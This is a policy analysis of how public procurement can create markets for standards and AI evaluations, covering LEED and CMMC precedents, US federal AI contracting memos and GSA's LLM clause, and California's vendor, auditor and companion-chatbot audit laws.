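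A public buyer can also settle which standard everyone uses. Developers may hesitate to build green if few architects know how, and architects won't learn a standard that nobody has asked for and a rival might replace. A city that requires the LEED green-building standard in its contracts gives both sides a reason to start. Simcoe and Toffel cite similar evidence that government purchases of cars that can run on either petrol or ethanol led local filling stations to supply more ethanol.

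Defence contracts spread a standard by passing it down the supply chain. The allegations against ILC included storing sensitive files with a cloud company that didn't meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's. Contractors with such files therefore have to buy cloud storage with FedRAMP-level security, although they aren't federal agencies. According to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026), Canada is introducing a supplier certificate with three levels much like the American ones and plans to add outside assessments to some defence contracts from spring 2027.

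But the government may choose the wrong standard. The main alternative to LEED was the Environmental Protection Agency's Energy Star label, and Simcoe and Toffel couldn't tell whether the cities locked the market into LEED or chose it when it was already winning. They see a greater risk when companies wrote the standard themselves to prevent stricter regulation.

The best evidence supports a third mechanism, in which public contracts create a supply of trained people whom private customers can then hire. In 2004, the LEED exam cost about $350, and one website recommended a preparation course and 20 hours of study. An architect who passed it to work on a city hall could use the same skills on a private office block in the next town, which may be why the effect crossed city limits.

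To test this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at cities that had no rule themselves. When other cities 25 to 50 miles away had adopted rules, more accredited professionals worked nearby, which led private developers to register more LEED projects. Each private registration also led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. If developers and professionals are waiting for each other, both effects must exist, but finding them doesn't prove that this waiting was the obstacle.

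The method assumes that a rule 25 to 50 miles away affects local developers only through the supply of professionals. This assumption would be wrong if, say, developers across a region expected stricter rules everywhere and began to prepare.

A public rule can make things worse for private customers while new assessors are being trained. If the Pentagon had sent tens of thousands of suppliers to 92 assessment organisations, a commercial manufacturer that wanted a security audit from one of them might have had to wait longer or pay more. Simcoe and Toffel found no clear crowding out of this kind in green purchasing, but an architect can qualify much faster than a new assessment organisation.

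Private customers also need a reason to adopt the government's standard. Studies have found that LEED buildings rent for 3 to 5 percent more, so a developer could profit from meeting the standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting similar results where buyers get few direct benefits, where the government is a small customer, or where the standard is already mature. Banks might therefore copy a government requirement to test AI models for data leaks. They might not copy a requirement to test whether a model helps people make weapons, even if the government had made that test cheaper and trained people to run it.

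### Paper compliance and suppliers who leave

Certificates can reward the wrong things. LEED emphasises a building's design more than the energy it uses, and evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. A pass mark can also lower quality, because a supplier that would have exceeded the standard may do only enough to meet it.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about CMMC in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, calling it a check at one point in time. She also said CMMC didn't address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks. Her objection about timing applies at least as much to the self-assessments the Pentagon kept. FedRAMP's automated checks may catch problems sooner, but only in things software can measure.

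Fixed costs also favour large companies. SmartCert's quote comes to about $40,000 per employee. A company with 500 people that paid three times SmartCert's total quote would spend $1,200 per employee. A rule meant to improve a market's security can therefore leave fewer competitors, and the remaining companies can charge the government more.

Some suppliers may stop selling to the government altogether. In MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, Davies said compliance costs and the shortage of assessors were leading small companies to opt out of Pentagon contracts. DefenseScoop reported that government research had also suggested the next phase would drive many businesses out of defence work. A company that leaves has no reason to meet the standard, so its private customers don't benefit from the rule either.

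Losing a supplier may be the right outcome if it can't protect sensitive drawings, but some suppliers are hard to replace. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the November hearing that her company depends on specialists in work such as heat treatment. These specialists need the full engineering drawings, because redacting the sensitive parts would remove details they need to do the job. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that she and other witnesses wanted clearer marking, and that two of them proposed secure online workspaces so that each small supplier wouldn't have to build its own.

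The pause also creates a problem because public buying helps a market get started only if suppliers believe the demand will last. Companies that paid for a CMMC certificate before July lost much of their advantage over rivals that had waited, and assessment firms that hired for November lost the customers they expected, so both may wait longer next time.

The certificate still has some value. On November 23, during the suspension, the technology contractor Brillient (2026) announced that an outside assessor had certified it at Level 2, and presented this as proof that agencies, large contractors and manufacturers could rely on. This is one company's press release, and Brillient may have begun the process before the Pentagon changed its mind. A better measure of private demand would be the number of suppliers that start a new assessment while no Pentagon contract requires one.

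## US federal contracts as a way to set AI requirements

The US government issued detailed rules for its AI purchases in 2024 and has since replaced them once and added to them twice. Two offices write most of the terms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies what their AI contracts must contain. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, so one clause in its standard terms can apply to many vendors. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main catalogue, which state and local governments can also use, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

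### Three memos in 15 months

The first memo, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024), focused on AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies buying such systems had to consider asking for eight kinds of information, including the system's performance across demographic groups, the source of its training data and its known limitations. Where appropriate, contracts had to require vendors to provide the results of discrimination tests or an equally detailed third-party evaluation. Vendors of facial recognition were to submit their systems to a federal testing programme where practicable.

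The terms for these riskier systems applied from December 1, 2024. The rest of the memo covered contracts whose bidding opened on or after March 23, 2025. The new administration replaced the whole memo eleven days after that date.

Its successor, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, kept much of the language on testing. Agencies must try out products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep monitoring the system afterwards, for example every quarter. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. An agency can also let the vendor run the tests, but must then ask for enough detail for someone else to repeat them, if practicable.

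The 2024 memo and the 2025 memo, M-25-22, differ only slightly in wording, but the differences matter for the evaluation market. M-25-22 includes no contract term for discrimination tests or third-party evaluations. The 2024 memo said contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing how they test and what they find, whereas M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure. A vendor could therefore insist that a bad result stay inside the government, so a hospital or bank considering the same product would not see it.

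M-25-22 covers contracts whose bidding opened on or after September 30, 2025. Going by the dates in the two memos, neither memo's general terms applied to bidding that opened in the six months before that. A vendor that had hired testers in early 2025 to meet the first memo would have gained little from it.

The third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out an executive order against "woke AI" that President Trump signed in July 2025. It adds two requirements for large language models (LLMs). They must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

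M-26-04 applies to every LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It does not cover national security systems or models that agencies get under a free open-source licence. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What a vendor has to hand over

M-26-04 sets a minimum of four items:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model
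- a model card or similar document, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the two principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough

Large developers already produce most of this for their other customers, so the minimum gives them almost no reason to buy a new test.

An agency can ask for more if its plans call for it, such as offering a chatbot to the public. It might ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to paired prompts, such as the same question about a Republican and a Democratic senator. The agency can also ask whether any of the training was done abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. But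 OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Many agencies buy AI models through resellers, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB acknowledges that what these agencies learn depends on whether the developer is willing to help.

Under the memo, agencies should declare these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) says the word "material" could also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, the law behind the $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Act triples the government's damages and adds a penalty for each false invoice.

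That threat should deter a vendor from inventing a benchmark score, but it is weaker when the government pays almost nothing. Some AI companies have sold their models to agencies for $1 or less, so if a court based damages on the price, triple damages would be $3 or less.

### Who checks the vendor's answers

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that M-26-04 leaves too much to the companies. The memo asks for the vendor's own evaluations but doesn't mention independent ones, and it doesn't specify how detailed a model card should be. xAI's model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

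An agency that writes its own test questions and keeps them private can catch a vendor that has trained its model for a published bias test. Agencies are already supposed to do this under M-25-22, which M-26-04 adds to but does not replace. The rules therefore provide for independent testing, but agencies may not carry it out. Hickok cites a government statement that the models on USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, have no guardrails beyond those their providers supply.

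Hickok also criticises the feedback channel because complaints go to the vendor, which decides whether to act. This criticism is only partly fair, since M-26-04 separately orders agencies to create a process for their staff to report violations. Members of the public who get a bad answer from a government chatbot, however, have no such process.

Existing contracts are a larger gap because agencies need to add the new terms to them only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Most big developers had signed contracts before OMB issued the memo. xAI's 18-month deal dates from September 2025, so agencies could keep using Grok on the old terms until spring 2027.

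Grok is also the main test of whether the government will enforce its principles. A coalition that includes Hickok's group warned OMB that Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The White House's science adviser had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform available to about 3 million people. M-26-04 doesn't bind national security systems. That exemption may cover some of the Pentagon's use of Grok, but it doesn't cover use in civilian agencies.

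### GSA's standard clause

GSA has turned these policies into a contract clause, 552.239-7001, which became mandatory in new GSA solicitations on October 19, 2026. Contracting officers can also add it to older contracts. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules made without the usual rulemaking. A deviation lasts until the agency withdraws it or writes it into the regulations (GSA, 2026). GSA promises formal rulemaking later, so the terms could change again.

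According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An agency needs the clause when it buys a chatbot for its caseworkers, but normally not when it hires an accounting firm whose staff use a chatbot in the back office.

The government can run its own automated tests of the model, covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government," as quoted by FedScoop (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Under GSA's first draft of the clause, vendors would provide an interface for the government to run its benchmarks on the live system, and the government could keep its questions secret.

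The government's right to test models could become the most useful term in the clause. Secret questions can't leak into training data, and agencies can repeat automated tests after every update at little expense. But the clause doesn't require anyone to test, and an agency that tests only for political slant won't find out whether the model helps people write malware.

Vendors also have to report several kinds of events. The table combines deadlines from Legal 500 and Will.

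| Event | When the vendor has to tell the government |
|---|---|
| Adding or replacing a model | 30 days before |
| A change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | Within 7 days |
| A supplier announces that it will retire a model | Within 5 business days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

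The seven-day rule is unusual because it requires vendors to tell customers about a weaker safeguard even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But in the first draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified the problem, and a vendor that doesn't retest its model after an update may never identify it. The notice can also come after the change. If a developer loosens a filter on a Monday and realises the effect that Friday, an agency could use the weaker version for 11 days before it is told.

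The government can suspend use of a model "at any time". The prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, must also pass many of its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI. This process, which lawyers call flowdown, extends rules for a small software company to the developer whose model it rents. The small company is still responsible for meeting those rules, and it may have little power to make a large developer accept new terms.

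For systems that work in several steps, such as AI agents, the clause requires a record that officials can inspect. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that this record is a summary of the steps the system logs, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A vendor that builds this logging for agencies may be able to sell it to businesses too.

### How the clause changed in seven months

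GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, as part of a routine update to its catalogue, and gave companies two weeks to comment. A consultant with nearly 20 years' experience of GSA contracts had never seen such a large change introduced that way, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. GSA extended the deadline, published a second draft in June, held a listening session and received more than 75 comments before it issued the final text on September 28.

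| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI the contractor sells or uses in its work for the government | LLMs that process government data | Products with an LLM as a material feature that handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Allowed within limits; vendors must maximise use of American-run LLMs | Similar to June, with exceptions for fully open models |
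| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A firm duty to follow them | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after a warning and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

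Most changes favoured vendors, but not all. The June draft was stricter on neutrality than the March one, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes. It also barred vendors from introducing bias through training data, instructions or other settings, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause dropped those duties, which left vendors with a vaguer standard to meet. It also gave the government a broader right of suspension, so an agency can stop using a product even if it has not failed a test.

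The rules also treat open models unevenly. Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, whose design, code, training data and weights are all published. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, for which only the weights are published. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that a federal contractor is using it, and may not have agreed to any terms. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had called the June draft's flowdown duties for these developers unworkable.

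Other companies wanted the duties to depend on who handles the data. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause moved in that direction. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology vendors, saw many improvements in the final clause but said that parts of it could still keep companies out of the public sector (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

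Civil-society groups mostly welcomed the final version. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it left less room for "political weaponization", though an administration could still use the loose wording to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles, which she thought reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

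McSherry's objection also matters for the evaluation market, because evaluators can't build a reliable test for a standard that depends on what current officials consider ideological, as they can for a factual question such as the date of a battle. A company that invested in a test for the official standard might have to start again after the next election.

The clause mostly protects the government as a customer. It keeps agency data out of other companies' training runs, makes it easier to switch vendors and encourages accurate answers, all of which a bank might also want. The government's right to test for safety and the notice of weaker safeguards could protect outsiders, but that depends on what officials do with the information.

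### The government's own testers

Officials who want to use that right need people who know how to test frontier models. Much of this expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and GSA has partnered with it on evaluation. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

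That early work focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, where most potential victims are outsiders, while the purchasing memos focus on whether answers are accurate and neutral. If GSA used the partnership to ask CAISI for help writing its automated tests, the tests could cover both sets of concerns, because the clause already lists safety among the permitted subjects.

CAISI's agreements and the process under Executive Order 14409 are both voluntary, so the government, much like METR, depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Unlike METR, the government is also a customer, so it could refuse to buy a model that CAISI hasn't tested. GSA's clause only lets the government examine a product it is already using, by which time the developer has released the model and other customers may have had it for months.

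### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

A large customer can also pressure a vendor to weaken its safety rules. Anthropic restricted the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department adopted a policy that it could make "all lawful use" of the technology, which Anthropic says would have eliminated those restrictions. After the company refused, the government banned its products across federal agencies and designated it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the decision in court, FedScoop reported in March 2026. GSA also removed the company from its catalogue, according to Mondaq.

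The two sides have kept dealing with each other to some extent, since Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected officials and courts decide what the military may do, and that a general who relies on a system doesn't want its maker to veto a lawful order during an operation. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Surveillance laws also predate software that can read millions of messages in an afternoon, so lawful uses may include much more than legislators intended. The disagreement is partly about who should set limits until the law is updated.

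GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have extended the Pentagon's demand to ordinary AI vendors. It would have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

A vendor can restrict how its model is used through its terms of service, through filters and instructions around the model, or by training the model to decline certain requests. The draft would have overridden the terms of service and required vendors to switch off filters that enforced their own policies, but it said vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer that wanted to keep its restrictions would therefore have had a reason to train them into the model, where they are harder to adjust for a customer with a legitimate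 need.

The same draft would have made vendors remove some safeguards for the government and report any change that weakened the others. The draft also fits poorly with M-26-04, which requires every vendor to provide its acceptable use policy. Under the March terms, an agency would have received a list of forbidden uses that the vendor couldn't enforce against it.

The June draft dropped the broad licence and limited government use to the purposes in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the final version of GSA's clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements, so a restriction that appears only in the terms of service does not apply if it conflicts with the clause.

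### A safety review before federal sales

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed requiring AI models to pass a safety review before their developers can sell them to the federal government. The effect would depend on how many developers would rather give up federal sales than comply.

The direct revenue at stake looks small for the largest companies. xAI charged $0.42 per agency for its 18-month deal, and OpenAI's contract cost $1. Defence contracts are larger, and in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed ones worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, earning the full $200 million in a single year would add 1 percent.

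But the nominal prices also suggest that companies badly want government customers. A developer that nearly gives its product away expects to gain something else, perhaps paid contracts later, a reputation for trustworthiness, or millions of officials used to its software. A company that refused a safety review would lose those benefits too, and its rivals could take its place.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases four models a year and each review costs it $3 million, including staff time, so complying costs $12 million a year. If federal sales bring in $30 million of annual profit, the developer will agree to the reviews. If they bring in $5 million, it will refuse unless it values the future business at more than $7 million a year. It could also submit only one model a year, for $3 million, and sell agencies that version while other customers get the newer ones.

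A review required only for models sold to federal agencies would have a serious weakness if developers could sell agencies an older model and leave their newest unreviewed, because the newest models are usually the most capable and the least understood. It would also miss models that a developer uses only internally. The government could address the first problem by requiring a review of a developer's most capable released model before the company could sell any model to an agency. That would make the requirement more useful to outsiders but also more expensive, so more developers might stop selling to the government.

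Companies might also sell through an intermediary. While OpenAI and Anthropic waited for FedRAMP security approval, they offered their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, which let agencies rely on the platforms' own security checks. Relying on the platform's checks can make sense for security, much of which depends on the servers, but it wouldn't work for a safety review. A safety requirement would have to apply to the model, whoever sells it, because a model that helps someone make a weapon can do so on any server.

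Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence on which developers could give up federal contracts. The company was willing to lose its federal customers, and risked losing some private ones that also hold defence contracts, to keep two restrictions. Another developer might accept similar losses to avoid a safety review it considered intrusive, but it would find the decision harder to explain. Anthropic was defending a public position that many of its staff and customers presumably supported.

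Companies that depend on government contracts have less choice. Palantir earns a large share of its revenue from governments, and many smaller contractors sell only to governments. These companies pay frontier developers for access to their models, so they would look for a model that had passed the review. If enough of them did, a developer could have a reason to comply even if it had little interest in selling directly to agencies.

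The government's threat to stop buying must also be believable. Only a few companies supply it with frontier models, and officials who already depend on one of them will look for reasons to keep it, much as the EPA hesitated to shut down the car industry. The record so far is mixed. The government banned a major developer, but it did so because the developer refused to loosen its own restrictions, and it kept buying Grok after warnings about that model's answers.

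Whoever runs the review would also decide what "safe" means. An administration could use the review to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, or to reject models whose answers it dislikes. Naming the dangers in a statute and having CAISI publish its methods would limit that discretion. A statute would also be harder to replace than OMB's 2024 memo, so evaluators could hire staff with less risk that the work might disappear within a year.

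## California's vendor rules and approved AI verifiers

California both buys AI products and regulates many of the companies that make them. About two-thirds of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, by the governor's count. In 2026 the state began work on safety terms for its own AI purchases. It also passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and a third that requires some companies to buy an audit.

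### What vendors would attest to

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on March 30. It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for state contracts. A company that wants to sell to the state would attest to its policies and safeguards, and explain them, in at least these areas:

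- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

Most victims of these harms would not be parties to the contract, whereas GSA's federal clause mainly protects the government as a customer. The order doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the departments were free to add them.

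Like the federal minimum, an attestation creates little demand for testing, because a large developer can describe the policies it already has. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a vendor could face claims for defrauding the government if it misrepresents its safeguards. But a company can truthfully say that it has a policy against bias even if its model is badly biased. If a vendor had to certify how often its model fails a particular test, it would have to run the test, and someone could later show that the reported rate was false.

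The order binds state agencies, not companies. The certifications "may be incorporated" into contracts, so the state can decline to use them. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* points out that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

Ropes & Gray thinks AI terms in state contracts may be safer from federal challenge than rules for the whole industry. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of those laws, but its proposal would exempt a state's own procurement and use of AI.

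The recommendations were due on July 28, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the state had published them, so vendors still didn't know what they would have to certify or whether anyone would check. The order itself required only recommendations, though the state may have started requiring vendors to address these risks. In September, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described it as doing so.

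N-5-26 also says that if the state's chief information security officer finds that the federal government has improperly labelled a company a supply chain risk, the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from it. Ropes & Gray reports that many people saw this provision as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The statewide Claude agreement

Three months later, on June 29, Newsom announced that state agencies could buy Anthropic's assistant Claude at half price per seat. The Governor of California (2026) offered the same discount to cities and counties, with free training and technical help from Anthropic. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) noted that the federal government still treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

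The deal came a month before the certifications were due, so it couldn't have included their final versions. The state's announcements don't mention any safety or testing terms, though the contract may contain some. N-5-26 also directs agencies to give employees vetted tools with appropriate privacy and cybersecurity safeguards. But in the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, department director Chris Given presented the state's purchasing power as a way to get new tools quickly at the best price.

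California bargained much as a private company would. A discount benefits the state's budget, while an extra safety test would mostly benefit people who aren't party to the contract.

The state could trade some of one for the other. Suppose it buys 20,000 seats with a list price of $40 a month, or $9.6 million a year. Accepting a 45 percent discount instead of 50 percent would cost it $480,000, which could pay for an independent evaluation that every other Claude customer could read. (These prices are made up.)

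### Six high-risk systems the state hadn't counted

A buyer can attach safety terms only to purchases it recognises as risky. State law requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that agencies use, develop or buy, and report on it every year. Officials reported none in 2025. In June 2026 they reported six, including systems they had failed to report the year before, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

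The legal definition may explain part of the error. An automated decision system can use ordinary statistics or machine learning, as long as it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces officials' judgment in decisions that materially affect people. An official who bought a scoring tool as "analytics" five years ago may not think of it as AI.

If the official doesn't recognise it, nobody asks the vendor for a certification, however strict the certification is. N-5-26 also doesn't change existing contracts, so any of the six systems that came from a vendor could keep running on the old terms until the agency renews its contract or replaces it.

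California could reduce this problem by making vendors declare whether their product meets the legal definition, since they usually know more about how it works. Vendors might still choose the answer that suits them, as New York employers can when they decide whether the city's audit law covers them. But a signed declaration would give the state a record to check, and a false declaration could lead to a claim for damages.

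### Registered auditors and approved verifiers

On September 9, Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for a more expert group, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
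| Who needs the status | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit, from 2029 | Nobody |
| Basis for getting it | Supplying information about services, credentials and methods | Demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Who may pay for an audit | The audited company, at a reasonable rate | The assessed company, at market rates and regardless of the result |
| How to lose it | Removal from the register for breaking the rules | Suspension or termination, for example over a conflict of interest |

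Newsom called the laws the first of their kind in the nation. Virginia had already approved a law on IVOs in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), so his claim is more accurate for California's compulsory register than for its voluntary credential.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the full independence rules. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It can't audit a system it helped design or operate. It also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit.

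These rules could keep Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, from conducting a covered audit of Anthropic, though the agency would have to decide whether that relationship is close enough to disqualify Accenture. They could also keep Apollo Research from auditing a company's controls if those controls included Apollo's own monitoring product.

The rules for auditors who want to work for a client are looser. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law's ban covers only the time the person is working on the audit, so an auditor can seek a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished.

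A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies AB 1405's independence and reporting rules. This avoids duplicate regulation, but expertise in auditing accounts doesn't necessarily help someone judge whether an AI system is safe.

AB 1405 is also narrower than its title suggests. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may not count unless a state law requires controls against that danger. Evaluators that run only such tests might therefore not need to register.

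Auditors must give the client a report that describes the audit's limits, including any important evidence or access they didn't get. Apollo negotiated a similar right at OpenAI. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so customers and researchers may never learn about those gaps.

The register could be expensive for small firms. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state could charge less and pay the rest from general taxes.

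### What a company gains from an audit

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires companies to buy an audit, and SB 813 includes an explicit provision to that effect. Illinois went further in July with a law requiring major frontier developers to have annual third-party audits, as StateScoop notes.

SB 813 offers a legal benefit, but legislators weakened it several times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. The immunity was an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury could defeat the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time.

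A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care (drafts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An injured person could still have won by proving that the developer was careless.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A court can consider the audit and decide how much weight to give it. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

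A hypothetical example shows how much the wording affects demand. Suppose a developer expects to lose $5 million from lawsuits over a model, and an audit costs $1 million. To isolate the legal benefit, assume the audit finds nothing that needs fixing.

| Legal effect of the audit | Assumed cut in expected losses | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 100% | $5 million | Yes |
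| Presumption of reasonable care | 50% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Evidence a court may consider | 10% | $500,000 | No |

Companies would buy more audits if the benefit were stronger, but a complete defence would also create moral hazard and encourage developers to look for the most lenient certifier. The final wording reduces both problems but gives companies only a weak reason to buy.

As in New York, an audit could also help the plaintiff. Under AB 1405, the auditor must list each deficiency and, where appropriate, describe how to fix it. SB 813 doesn't specify which side an audit should help.

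The benefit also applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under SB 813. The agency hasn't identified any yet, so a company that buys an audit now can't be sure the audit will qualify. The agency should, where practicable, accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere, so an audit done for Illinois might eventually count in California too.

### Compulsory audits of chatbots for children

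SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, does require companies to buy audits. Newsom signed it a day after the two auditing laws, and it covers companion chatbots that children can use. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version an important step in the right direction, but it and its allies opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

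From July 2027, operators will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or substantially change an existing one. They also need safeguards such as a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Existing operators must have an independent child-safety audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. They need an extra audit before any major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

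GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, about nine times the theoretical maximum yearly penalty for an employer under New York City's audit law. It is less clear how a court would count the affected children if the violation were a missing audit.

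Two exemptions will keep the market small at first. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until 2032, and companies that keep children off their chatbots don't need one at all. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide but says the number of operators in the state is unknown. If ten operators were large enough and each paid $200,000 every two years, auditors would earn a total of $1 million a year. If 100 operators needed audits after 2032, the total would rise to $10 million a year.

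The law is less demanding about the audit itself. The auditor has to report on the company's policies and controls and describe the tests done to see whether its safeguards work. The law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot while posing as a child. An auditor could meet the requirements by checking documents alone, although a careful one would also test the product.

SB 1119 contains two alternative sections on audits, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 passed. The section that now applies leaves the rules on auditor independence to AB 1405 and omits a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

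AB 1405's detailed independence rules may not cover some of the first audits. Companies have until January 1, 2029 to complete those audits, but the rules apply only to registered auditors, and auditors don't have to register until that same day. An operator could therefore hire an unregistered auditor in 2028. SB 1119 would still require an independent third party, but it defines independence in far less detail.

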